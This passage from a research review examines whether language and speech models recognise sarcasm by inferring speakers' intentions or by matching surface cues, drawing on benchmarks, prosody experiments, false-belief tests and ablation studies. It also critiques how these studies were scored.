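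They leave open whether the models have developed a rough theory of mind or answer from statistical regularities in language. If it is the latter, people might understand some irony this way too. The stories were not written to separate the two explanations. In the car, everybody can hear the fighting, so no answer turns on what the father thinks his children know. (Tests with altered stories can vary this.)

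### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 a general-purpose model could match a specially trained sarcasm detector without any training on the task. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini correctly classified an average of 73.1 per cent of posts from two collections of political debate and one of tweets. BERT, an older and far smaller model, averaged 71.8 per cent after training on each collection. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes large language models as the best sarcasm detectors available, but adds that their performance depends on the prompt's wording and that they have trouble with cultural nuance.

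Asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason before it answered didn't help. The same experiments tried three published methods of getting a model to work through contradictions and other signs of sarcasm, and the average score fell slightly with each, to between 70.2 and 72.2 per cent. One would expect this if the posts lacked the context needed to recognise sarcasm, such as what had happened before someone wrote a tweet, because reasoning can't supply that information.

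The experiments were meant to test a system that divides the task among several copies of the model, or agents. This system raised the average only slightly, to 75.0 per cent. On the older debate collection it scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini alone. Every score on that collection is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of about 200 posts, so the difference would be about four posts. On the newer debate collection, BERT and the whole system both scored 79.1 per cent.

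The designers then removed one part at a time. Removing the intention score lowered accuracy substantially on all three collections, while removing the measure of how far the literal meaning departed from the expectation lowered it less. Removing a simpler signal, which records only whether the literal meaning and the expectation had opposite sentiments, made almost no difference on tweets. The designers conclude that detecting sarcasm requires reasoning about the speaker's intention.

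The ablation doesn't show that language models infer a speaker's intention. The intention score comes from asking GPT-4.1-mini how well a remark fits a typical sarcastic intention, which is very close to asking whether the remark is sarcastic. A drop in accuracy without the score is therefore unsurprising.

The system wrongly classified the post "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness" as sincere. The literal meaning scored 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The friend at the window could compare the woman's remark with the rain he saw, but the collections contain single posts without their background, so the context agent has to infer a situation from the post itself. Here it evidently produced a pleasant one. The normal expectation for that situation was also 0.8, so the system found no clash and gave an intention score of only 0.1.

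A person could still guess that the post is sarcastic, because the praise is overdone and people in political debates rarely talk about the warmth of human goodness. Both are surface cues, and on collections like these, recognizing such cues well may help a model more than a good theory of mind would.

Wen and Tian (2025), in *Understanding ironic utterances*, compared ChatGPT-4o with people on several types of irony. Both scored perfectly on irony in pictures, irony that combined pictures with text, and situational irony, in which events turn out contrary to expectation, as when a fire station burns down. ChatGPT-4o had significant difficulty only with verbal irony. The difficulty may lie in inferring a speaker's intention, which situational irony doesn't require. But the perfect scores also mean that the other items were too easy to reveal any weakness, so the contrast may partly reflect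 differences in difficulty.

Wen and Tian conclude from ChatGPT-4o's responses that it relies mainly on Grice's maxim of truthfulness and on inferences about how the people in the conversation are related. Applying the maxim amounts to noticing that a remark is plainly untrue, which doesn't distinguish sarcasm from a mistake. The relationship between the speakers could help to rule out a mistake or a lie, or it could be a cue for sarcasm by itself.

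Some newer benchmarks are deliberately harder. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a model has to label three Reddit posts at once and gets credit only if all three labels are right. A model that labels three-quarters of single posts correctly would pass only about 42 per cent of these triples, so its score would look much worse than on a test of single posts. Kazemi and colleagues also replaced or modified each task in the benchmark until two reference models scored below 70 per cent. Low scores were therefore partly a condition for including a task, and they shouldn't count as a finding about sarcasm. Harder questions also don't correct bad labels. If a Reddit user left the tag off a sarcastic comment, a model that recognises the sarcasm will be marked wrong.

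### Naming what the speaker feels

The lowest recent scores come from a benchmark that tests sarcasm indirectly. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 short scenes, 60 of them with a sarcastic or ironic remark. In one, a programmer has accidentally wiped out most of a day's work, and a teammate sighs and says, "Well, that went... great." The model has to choose the speaker's main emotion from joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation.

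Seven models averaged 15.2 per cent correct on the sarcastic scenes, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. This was their lowest average for any of the five types of remark. The best three models each got 11 of the 60 scenes right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini each got seven. Human annotators agreed with one another more on these scenes than on the other types. Chun and colleagues infer that people use cues to sarcasm that current models can't get from text.

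A model can understand the teammate's sarcasm and still fail the item. The official answer is sadness, so a model that chose anger would score no better than one that chose joy, even though it had seen that the remark was insincere and the speaker unhappy. The first-order part of the task therefore requires much more than recognising sarcasm, because the model has to pick one particular unpleasant feeling among several. The task doesn't test second-order inference, because the model is never asked what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

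The scoring lowers the results further. When a model gave an emotion that wasn't on the list, Chun and colleagues converted it to the nearest one that was. They converted "sarcasm", which appeared in ten replies, to disgust, the right answer to only about 4 per cent of the scenes. They also marked a reply wrong if their program couldn't find an answer in it, which happened with 37 per cent of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28 per cent from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored 19 per cent in the published ranking, but about 26 per cent of the replies that the program could read were right. The top-ranked model, Llama 3.1 70B, had no unreadable replies and scored 25 per cent.

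The comparison with people is misleading too. Chun and colleagues set the best model's 25 per cent against "54% human majority agreement". That figure is the share of scenes on which two of the three annotators chose the same emotion and the third chose another, not how often people are right. On nearly a third of the scenes all three disagreed, and a further reviewer had to settle the answer. Across the whole benchmark, any two annotators picked the same emotion only about 32 per cent of the time. A person who hadn't helped to write the answers might not do much better on the test than the models.

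There is probably still a gap, especially for sarcasm, where the annotators agreed most and the models did worst. A fairer test would give credit for any unpleasant emotion, or ask whether the speaker meant what she said before asking how she felt.

Asking the models to reason through the literal meaning, the context and the speaker's state of mind barely changed the average, which rose from 20.0 to 20.2 per cent of all scenes. Showing them three worked examples lowered it to 18.9. GPT-5-mini improved with reasoning, from 18.7 to 24.3 per cent, but its unreadable replies also disappeared, which could explain the whole gain. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released considerably more capable ones.

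## Whether speech models use tone of voice

In TASIT, Gary's remark about Ruth's sister has the same transcript whether he is sincere or sarcastic. A voice assistant that converts speech to text before passing it to a language model therefore loses the evidence a viewer needs to tell which he is, however good the model is. An audio language model takes the recording itself as input, so it could in principle tell the two performances apart by Gary's voice.

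### What happens to tone inside the model

In a speech model, an encoder usually turns the sound into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer. Information about tone could be lost at any of these steps. The encoder is an obvious place to look for this loss, because many encoders derive from Whisper, which OpenAI trained mainly to transcribe and translate speech.

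In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the loss using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They trained simple classifiers to identify the style from a model's internal numbers, then tested them on a speaker left out of the training data. Late in the encoder, the classifiers were right 82 to 85 per cent of the time for three audio language models and for Whisper itself, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

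The models' answers reflected much less of this information. When the researchers asked them to describe the speaker's tone, Qwen2-Audio was right about 20 per cent of the time, Chroma 23 per cent and Qwen2.5-Omni 54 per cent. Chroma answered "angry" for all seven styles of "Go to hell!", even when the speaker was laughing. Koduru and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Omni did better because its developers had trained it to produce speech as well as text.

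This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the seven styles, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used easier tasks, such as telling a question from a statement. In eight of the eleven combinations of model and task they tested, the correct answer could be read from the language model's late layers. But in seven of those eight, the recording still helped the model less than a written note about the speaker's tone did.

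Peng and Nuchged also altered the internal numbers directly, and the answers shifted as they had predicted, so this information can affect what a model says. But the alterations mostly pushed a model towards one answer rather than making it more accurate. In Phi-4-multimodal, much of the information about emotion was lost before it reached the language model, so the language model isn't always the source of the problem.

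### What sarcasm sounds like

Sarcastic voices vary a great deal, whereas happy and sad ones are fairly easy to describe. *Spoken in jest, detected in earnest* (Gao, Nayak and Coler, 2025) reviews studies in which English speakers were slower, louder and lower in pitch when they were sarcastic. Sarcastic Cantonese was also slower, but quieter and higher in pitch. Other researchers have found the opposite for pitch in both languages. Slow or drawn-out speech is one of the most consistent markers of sarcasm across languages.

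Listeners can recognise sarcasm from the voice alone, sometimes before they hear the word meant sarcastically. *Modeling Sarcastic Speech* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the voice carries substantial information about sarcasm when the wider conversation is missing.

Most of the recordings researchers use come from television series. MUStARD, the best-known English collection, has 690 clips from programmes such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, half of them sarcastic. An extended version, MUStARD++, has 1,202. Actors performing for a studio audience may exaggerate, and the audience's laughter can reveal that a line is sarcastic.

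A program built to detect sarcasm can detect some of it from the voice alone. *ProSarc* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the recording and looks for moments when the voice departs from the overall emotional tone of the remark. The detector had an F-score of 0.75 on MUStARD++ and 0.63 on spontaneous speech from podcasts. People judged that 12 of the 50 clips it was least sure about could not be classified without seeing the speaker.

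### Adding the recording to the transcript

General-purpose models have had less success. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni and the larger Qwen3-Omni on MUStARD++ and on 2,705 remarks from Chinese stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. After using software to reduce laughter and background noise, they gave the models five kinds of input. For two of these, they filtered out all sound above 300 hertz. The result is like a voice heard through a wall: the pitch, loudness and rhythm survive, but the words are unintelligible. These are Qwen3-Omni's F-scores on the largest portion of each collection:

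| Input | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Recording | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Filtered recording | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Transcript and recording | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Transcript and filtered recording | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Given only the filtered recording, Qwen3-Omni almost never answered that a remark was sarcastic. Qwen2.5-Omni gave that answer more often, but did not reliably pick out the sarcastic remarks. Neither model could therefore recognise sarcasm from prosody alone. The test was hard because the filter also removes much of the voice quality, such as the creak that often marks sarcasm in Mandarin. No human listeners took the test for comparison.

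The other scores are difficult to interpret, since a system that called every remark sarcastic would get 0.67, but the errors are more informative. When Qwen3-Omni received the recording as well as the transcript, the share of all remarks that were sincere but that it called sarcastic rose by 9.8 percentage points in English and 8.6 in Chinese. The share that were sarcastic but that it missed fell by 7.5 points in English and 9.7 in Chinese. These figures contradict Chen and colleagues' abstract, which says that audio did not improve the detection of real sarcasm.

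Overall, the recording made the model slightly less accurate in English and slightly more accurate in Chinese. It mainly made the model more likely to answer "sarcastic", whether or not the speaker was being sarcastic. The filtered recording had a similar effect, so pitch, loudness and timing were probably responsible. Qwen2.5-Omni changed in the same direction in Chinese but hardly at all in English.

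Qwen3-Omni writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the sincere line "You had no relationship!!", it described the voice as playful and the words as serious, and concluded from the clash that the speaker was being sarcastic. Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, but if it does here, the model used a rule about mismatches, much like the rule that praise for something bad is sarcasm. A speaker's tone can also clash with her words because she is nervous, excited or joking.

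### Changing the pitch and the pauses

To find out what caused the false alarms, Chen and colleagues measured 66 features of the recordings. In the English collection, sarcastic remarks were lower in pitch than sincere ones and had louder peaks. The false alarms had higher pitch peaks and more pauses than the sincere remarks that the model classified correctly. In Chinese, sarcastic remarks had more total pausing and more rises and falls in pitch, but the false alarms had a higher average pitch and irregular pauses. In both languages, the model seemed to treat expressive speech in general as sarcastic.

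On its own, the English comparison is weak evidence. Only four of the 66 features differed reliably, and chance alone would produce about three such differences.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested the explanation directly. They took other sincere remarks that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8 per cent and lengthened the pauses (by about half in English). The models classified 34 to 61 per cent of the altered English remarks as sarcastic, depending on the model and the input, and 19 to 41 per cent of the Chinese ones. The highest figure, 61 per cent, was for Qwen3-Omni with the transcript and the filtered recording.

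The pitch and pauses clearly affected the answers, but these percentages may overstate how much the direction of the change mattered. Every remark had been classified correctly before it was altered, so any change in the answers could only be for the worse. The reverse alteration corrected 30 to 56 per cent of false alarms, but those answers had all been wrong to begin with, so they could only improve. If many answers were borderline, almost any alteration might have changed them. Lowering the pitch of the correctly classified remarks would have been a useful comparison.

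Nobody checked how the altered remarks sounded to people, either. In earlier research, English listeners rated speech as more sarcastic when experimenters lengthened it and changed its pitch. Human listeners might therefore agree with some of the models' new "errors".

The effect was smaller in Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial model from Google DeepMind. Adding the recording to the English transcript increased its false alarms by 13.2 percentage points, but the alterations designed for the Qwen models changed only 5 to 17 per cent of its correct answers, depending on the language and input. Alterations based on Gemini's own false alarms worked better, especially on English recordings without a transcript. Gemini therefore seems to use somewhat different vocal cues to detect sarcasm, although in English they include higher pitch.

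### Keeping the words or keeping the prosody

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that prosody changes a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much prosody contributes compared with the words. In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) made four versions of each recording to separate the effects of prosody and wording. The first was the original. In the second, they flattened the pitch and evened out the loudness but left the words intelligible. (In Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words, they only halved the variation in pitch.) In the third, they kept the pitch movements but blurred the speech sounds so that the words were hard to make out. The fourth had both changes. The timing was the same in all four.

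They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen sarcastic remark a higher score than a randomly chosen sincere one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect system gets 1. Qwen3-Omni's score for a remark was based on how much more probability it gave to "Yes" than to "No" when asked if the speaker was sarcastic.

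| Version of the recording | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Words kept, prosody flattened | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Prosody kept, words blurred | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Prosody flattened, words blurred | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The English scores below 0.5 are partly due to length. Sarcastic remarks in MUStARD lasted 5.8 seconds on average and sincere ones 4.5, and the model gave lower scores to longer recordings when it could not make out the words. After Sun and colleagues balanced the remarks for length, the model scored higher when the recordings kept their words than when they kept their prosody, by 0.148 in Mandarin and 0.135 in English, or about 14 more correctly ranked pairs in every hundred. The advantage remained when a synthetic voice read the transcripts in a neutral tone, so it was not just a side effect of how the researchers had flattened the recordings.

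The model responded to prosody. When the words were blurred, keeping the natural pitch and loudness raised its sarcasm score for 75 per cent of the Mandarin remarks and 83 per cent of the English ones. But the increase was nearly as large for sincere remarks as for sarcastic ones. Someone who used the size of the increase to pick the sarcastic remark out of a pair would be right only 57 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 52 per cent in English. The model still answered "No" to every remark in both blurred versions. The higher scores are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that a lively voice makes sarcasm seem more likely whether or not the speaker is being sarcastic.

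The results for intelligible speech are more favourable to the model, since natural delivery helped it distinguish sarcasm in English. Flattening the delivery lowered its English AUROC by 0.106, and by 0.090 when Sun and colleagues compared only remarks by the same speaker. In Mandarin, the loss was 0.046, and it almost disappeared when they compared only remarks from the same conversation.

Flattening also made the English words harder to recognise, but this probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the model did little better with the clear synthetic voice (0.69). Some of the apparent benefit of natural delivery may have come from the studio audience's laughter. Sun and colleagues don't mention removing laughter from the original recordings, and the synthetic readings could not contain any. Chen and colleagues found that reducing laughter and noise generally lowered the Qwen models'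 scores, especially in English.

### Listeners and a model

A model that uses prosody might still use it differently from people. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (June 2026), Li, Nayak and Coler compared Qwen3-Omni with 66 listeners. They generated eight synthetic versions of each of 24 sentences that could be either sincere or sarcastic, covering every combination of fast or slow, loud or soft, and lively or flat speech. The listeners and the model rated on a five-point scale how sarcastic each version sounded.

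Listeners gave higher ratings to loud speech, and the model gave higher ratings to slow speech. Neither responded reliably to the other's cue, and their ratings of the different versions were not significantly correlated.

The model's preference has some basis, since slow speech is one of the better-established signs of sarcasm. The difference between fast and slow speech was also about twice as large as the difference between loud and soft speech, relative to the natural variation between recordings. The model may have responded to the larger change, while the listeners picked up on the smaller one.

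None of the recordings had a correct answer, because no speaker had meant anything by them. The listeners also agreed with one another very little, although their averages were stable. Their preference for loudness was a group average, and a single listener might have differed from it as much as the model did. Many of the listeners were not native English speakers.

The result also complicates Chen and colleagues' explanation. They raised the pitch and lengthened the pauses at the same time, so the longer pauses may have caused most of the effect.

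### Prompting for second-order reasoning

If a model picks up cues but doesn't consider what the speaker intends, telling it to do so might help. In *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts based on theory of mind for 24 tasks involving emotion. One task was to detect sarcasm in 500 clips from MUStARD. It belonged to the hardest group, for which the prompts were meant to elicit second-order reasoning about what other people believe about someone's state of mind.

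| Model | Accuracy with the ordinary prompt | Accuracy with the theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53.4% | 46.2% |

Fourteen of the 17 models improved. GPT-4o's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's amounts to 12 clips. Several of the smaller models stayed close to 50 per cent, the score for guessing, and Qwen2.5-Omni fell below it. Luo and colleagues think that weaker models can't reliably follow the longer reasoning and that they introduce mistakes into it.

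These results do not show that the second-order step helped. Luo and colleagues found that their prompts did better on average across the tasks than a simple request to think step by step, but they did not test a version with only the second-order step removed. Their prompts for the hardest tasks also tell the model to look for a conflict between literal and intended meaning. That instruction could improve a sarcasm score without any reasoning about what the speaker thinks the hearer believes.

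They also trained Qwen2.5-Omni on examples of this kind of reasoning and then rewarded it for good answers, which raised its accuracy on sarcasm to 70.1 per cent. The reward included a small bonus for using words such as "belief" and "intention", so the trained model's explanations will mention mental states whether or not it has inferred any. The clips also contained words and faces, so the results don't show that the model learned to use tone.

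### The resemblance to frontotemporal dementia

In Kosmidis and colleagues' study, patients with frontotemporal dementia were poor at recognizing sarcasm when only the speaker's voice and face conveyed it, but they understood it when the words made it clear. Qwen3-Omni has a similar weakness, since it recognized sarcasm better from words than from prosody.

Qwen3-Omni resembles the patients in few other ways. A viewer who misses the tone will usually take a sarcastic remark as sincere. Qwen3-Omni made a similar mistake when it had only prosody, but when it also had the transcript, prosody made it find sarcasm that wasn't there. It also had only modest success with words, ranking about one pair in five wrongly even with the original English recordings, whereas the patients understood the paradoxical scenes normally.

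The tasks also differ, because the patients could hear every word of the simple scenes, whereas Sun and colleagues made the words hard to understand, which made the audio unnatural. None of these sarcasm experiments gave a model the equivalent of Gary's two performances, in which one person says the same sentence sincerely and then sarcastically.

The causes are probably different too. Kosmidis and colleagues suggest that their patients had lost a skill. The models may never have learned it, because a system can largely transcribe speech and predict text without connecting tone of voice with what the speaker means. Peng and Nuchged's results suggest that some models retain information about tone but fail to use it. The patients' scores can't show whether the same was true of them.

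## Tests that separate intent inference from cue matching in a model

A model can pass most published sarcasm tests by detecting that someone has praised something bad. That cue can't distinguish between three stories in which a woman says "What lovely weather" during a downpour. In the first, she hasn't seen the rain, so she is mistaken. In the second, she has seen it but thinks her friend hasn't, so she is lying. In the third, she knows they have both seen it, so she is being sarcastic. If a model reads each story separately and has to answer "mistaken", "lying" or "sarcastic", only the facts about who knows what can lead it to the right answer.

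### Predicted scores

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of the three kinds of story. A system that treats any clash between the words and the weather as sarcasm gets every sarcasm story right and everything else wrong, so it scores 1/3, the same as random guessing.

A first-order reader works out only what the speaker believes. It always recognises when the speaker is mistaken. In the other two stories the speaker knows about the rain, so the reader has to guess between "lying" and "sarcastic". Its average score is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3, or 2/3. A second-order reader also works out what the speaker thinks her friend knows, and it gets all three stories right.

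A reader that always answers "lying" when the speaker knows the truth, much as Sullivan and colleagues' participants tended to, also averages 2/3. Giving credit only for a whole set of three shows the difference:

| How the system answers | Mistake | Lie | Sarcasm | Average | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sarcastic" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Guesses among all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/27 |
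| First-order, then guesses | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| First-order, then always "lying" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Second-order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A careless second-order reader might also average 2/3, but it would get some of the mistake stories wrong, whereas a first-order reader would confuse only lies and sarcasm.

The test needs many sets, each with a different situation and remark. With five sets, a first-order reader that guesses would get at least three completely right about one time in ten. With 40 sets, it would get about ten completely right on average, and at least 20 right fewer than one time in a thousand.

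### Closing off other cues

The weather stories need some changes before they can serve as a test. Only the liar has a stated motive (she wants her friend to come for a walk), so a model could learn that a stated motive signals a lie. The speaker should want the walk in all three stories.

The speaker and her friend see the rain together only in the sarcasm stories, so a model could identify sarcasm from that cue alone. Some sarcasm stories should put the two in different places, and some lies should put them in the same room, with one glancing out of the window while the other looks for her keys.

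A truthful remark provides another check. If the woman who knows about the rain says "What awful weather," she is sincere whether or not she thinks her friend has seen it. A model that still answers "lying" when his curtains are drawn is responding to the curtains. (This version needs "sincere" as a fourth answer.)

Some existing tests keep the remark the same and change the facts. In a pair of stories that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used, Simon tells Lara that a dress is clearly the perfect size and length for her. The dress fits in one version and is far too long in the other. A system that uses only the wording will get one version wrong. A rule that labels a remark sarcastic when it contradicts the facts will get both right, because Simon and Lara can both see the dress.

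The same limit applies to an experiment in *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026), in which Claude chose the facial expression, gestures and voice for a character's line. When Claude saw only the line, it never gave any of the three sarcastic remarks a delivery that clashed with the words. When it also saw the preceding conversation, it gave all three a clashing delivery. Claude was clearly using the context, but it could have done that without considering what anyone knew.

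A model may also choose the wrong label because it has lost track of the story. Testers can check this by asking whether it was raining, where each person was and what each of them had seen. They should ask each question in a fresh conversation, because a question about whether the speaker knows that her friend knows would otherwise act as a reminder, like the one in the story about Frank and the dirty dishes.

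The narrator can also give the answer away. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, discuss a story in which a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says video files. Those two words lead a reader to expect that somebody will be confused. "Little did she know" would similarly hint at a character's mistake about the weather. Testers could check for such hints by deleting every statement about who saw or heard what and keeping the rest of the wording. If the remaining text doesn't give the answer away, the score should fall to 1/3.

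The stories also have to be new to the model. James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 understood irony at least as well as people, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the items probably appeared in its training data. Hu, Sosa and Ullman add that a company can keep updating a closed model on the items it failed. They call this "training away" and compare it to adding entries to a multiplication table, which lets the model get more answers right even though it still can't multiply. They recommend testing open models that don't change.

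### Altered false-belief stories

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tasks. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99 per cent to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed the story so that Sam had no reason to believe the label:

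| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

One would expect these answers from a system that had learned how such stories usually end, but they also depended on trivial details of the prompt. When GPT-3.5 had to complete the transparent-bag story by saying what a delighted Sam loves to eat, it favoured "popcorn" by 58 per cent to 36. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate" for this ending too, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score, since someone who has learned to multiply doesn't fail as soon as the numbers get longer. But if one space can change the answer, any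 single result, including a failure, may be an accident, so testers need many versions of each alteration.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, wrote such versions for 40 stories. GPT-4 got 97.5 per cent right on the original stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object lay on top of them instead of inside. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7 and 71.4 per cent on those two alterations. GPT-4 was apparently better than the older model at the standard story but worse at handling cases where it didn't apply.

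Shapira and colleagues also wrote stories with a correct label, and most of the recent models handled these well, so those models weren't just assuming that every character was wrong. The researchers suggest that training a model to be helpful may lead it to treat every detail as relevant, including an unnecessary label.

The failures don't all concern beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories in small steps and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also point out that people do worse on the altered stories than on the originals, though models do even worse. In the weather stories, a model might not realise that a woman who hears drumming on the roof knows about the rain. Its wrong answer would then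 reflect a gap in its knowledge of roofs. Testers should give the same stories to people to see how hard such inferences are.

A study from Leiden suggests that models may handle non-literal remarks better than false beliefs. The study, first published as a paper in 2023 and later as a chapter of Van Dijk's thesis, *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025), compared 11 models with 73 children aged seven to ten. The researchers used each standard story in its original form, with new names and objects, and as a completely new story about the same kind of situation. On the new second-order false-belief story, even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below the children. On the Strange Stories, which cover lies, jokes, a misunderstanding, sarcasm and double bluff, rewriting barely changed the larger models' results, and GPT-4 scored close to perfect.

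This combination is strange if understanding sarcasm takes second-order inference. Van Dijk suggests that models learn to handle irony and sarcasm well because books and online forums contain so much of both, but get less practice from text at predicting where someone will go to look for an ice-cream van. That would support the cue-matching explanation, since a system can learn what sarcasm looks like from forums without tracking what anyone knows.

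But the contrast is based on very little evidence. Only one of the seven Strange Stories involves sarcasm, and the second-order result for new material seems to come from a single story, so a model could score below the children by misreading one paragraph. The children averaged only 0.23 out of 1 on the second-order task, partly because they had to type an explanation as well as an answer.

All these results come from models released by 2023. Current models may well answer the transparent-bag story correctly, either because they reason better or because their training data now includes Ullman's stories.

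### Varying what the speaker knows

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes a test that varies what the speaker knows, although it doesn't involve irony. Suppose someone in a stuffy room says that it is hot. If she doesn't know that the window handle is broken, she probably wants her companion to open the window. If she does know, she may just be complaining. The experimenters varied what simulated speakers and listeners knew about a broken window, then checked whether the listener's action fitted the likely meaning of the remark.

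Two of the tasks add second-order beliefs but state them outright, for example by telling the model that Mark knows that Kyle knows the window is broken. A model can therefore succeed by using the second-order belief without having to infer it. The weather stories should leave that inference to the model.

Wrong answers can show what kind of mistake a model made. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test about white lies, includes questions about what a liar thinks the other person believes. One kind of wrong answer misstates the other person's belief, another misstates what the liar thinks about it, and a third does both. A similar question would work for the lie about the weather, where the woman thinks her friend doesn't know about the rain but he has seen it. A model that answers "She thinks he knows" has probably reported what he knows instead of what she thinks he knows.

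*Assertion and Belief* (2026) compares a model's judgements as a listener with its judgements as a speaker, using sentences of the kind that the philosopher G. E. Moore found paradoxical, such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it." The experimenters describe situations that differ in what is true, what evidence the speaker has and what she believes. They test in which situations the model would say the sentence, and which situations it infers when someone else says it.

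As in Kao and Goodman's model of irony, the listener should weigh each situation by how likely it was beforehand and how likely a speaker in it would be to say the sentence. Suppose a language model infers a situation from the sentence, but its other answers imply that nobody in that situation would say it. Then the model can't be reasoning from its idea of the speaker, however likely the situation was. The opposite error, rejecting a situation in which a speaker would say the sentence, is less informative, because a listener may reject a situation just because it is rare. To test for that error, the experimenters describe the situation, leave out the statement of the speaker's belief, and ask whether her words make sense.

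The same check would work for sarcasm. Testers could ask a model whether the woman would make a sarcastic remark about the weather to someone she thinks doesn't know it is raining. If the model answers no but then calls the lie sarcastic, it is probably interpreting the remark by some other means.

Luo and colleagues' theory-of-mind prompt for sarcasm includes a step that separates sarcasm from a lie. In this step, the model has to consider whether the speaker wants her listeners to notice that she means something at odds with her words. But the clips they used were labeled only as sarcastic or not, so a model got no credit for ruling out a lie. Running the prompt on the three stories with and without that step would show whether the model can use it.

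### Switching off parts of a model

Even a model that got every set right might have used a cue that nobody thought to remove. Hu, Sosa and Ullman give the example of a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which is meant to detect self-recognition in animals, without recognising itself. They argue that researchers should study how a model gets from a person's actions to her beliefs, as well as whether its answers match people's. To do this, researchers can look inside the model and switch off parts of it, which is the closest counterpart to a brain lesion.

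A language model processes text in layers, and each layer outputs a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is called a unit, and its number for a given text is the unit's activation. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 units in all.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from brain imaging to find the units that matter for language. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then picked out the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings. They switched these units off and tested the model again. As a control, they switched off three random sets of the same size, since removing that many units might impair the model wherever they were.

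Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B still continued "jumps over the lazy dog" with random units switched off, but mostly repeated the word "fool" with its language units switched off. Across ten models, switching off one unit in 800 lowered scores on tests of grammar and comprehension when those were language units, but made little difference when they were chosen at random.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing ten false-belief stories with ten stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. The second set also involves outdated information, but doesn't require tracking what anyone believes. Only four of ten models did clearly worse on questions about characters' beliefs with the selected units switched off than with random units switched off.

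A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 language models on three false-belief benchmarks and had more discouraging results. Disabling the "theory-of-mind" units lowered scores no more than disabling random units or the ones that had responded least. Disabling units selected with hard and easy arithmetic problems lowered the false-belief scores more than disabling units selected with false-belief stories. Without these controls, researchers could have mistaken any drop in the scores for evidence of a theory-of-mind system.

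A unit can respond strongly to a kind of text without affecting the answer, much as an area of the brain can be active during a task that doesn't depend on it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, therefore selected neurons (units inside a layer) by their estimated effect. They wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail and had different answers. In one pair, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the model has to say how he feels. They scored each neuron with a formula:

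score = (activation in the original − activation in the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

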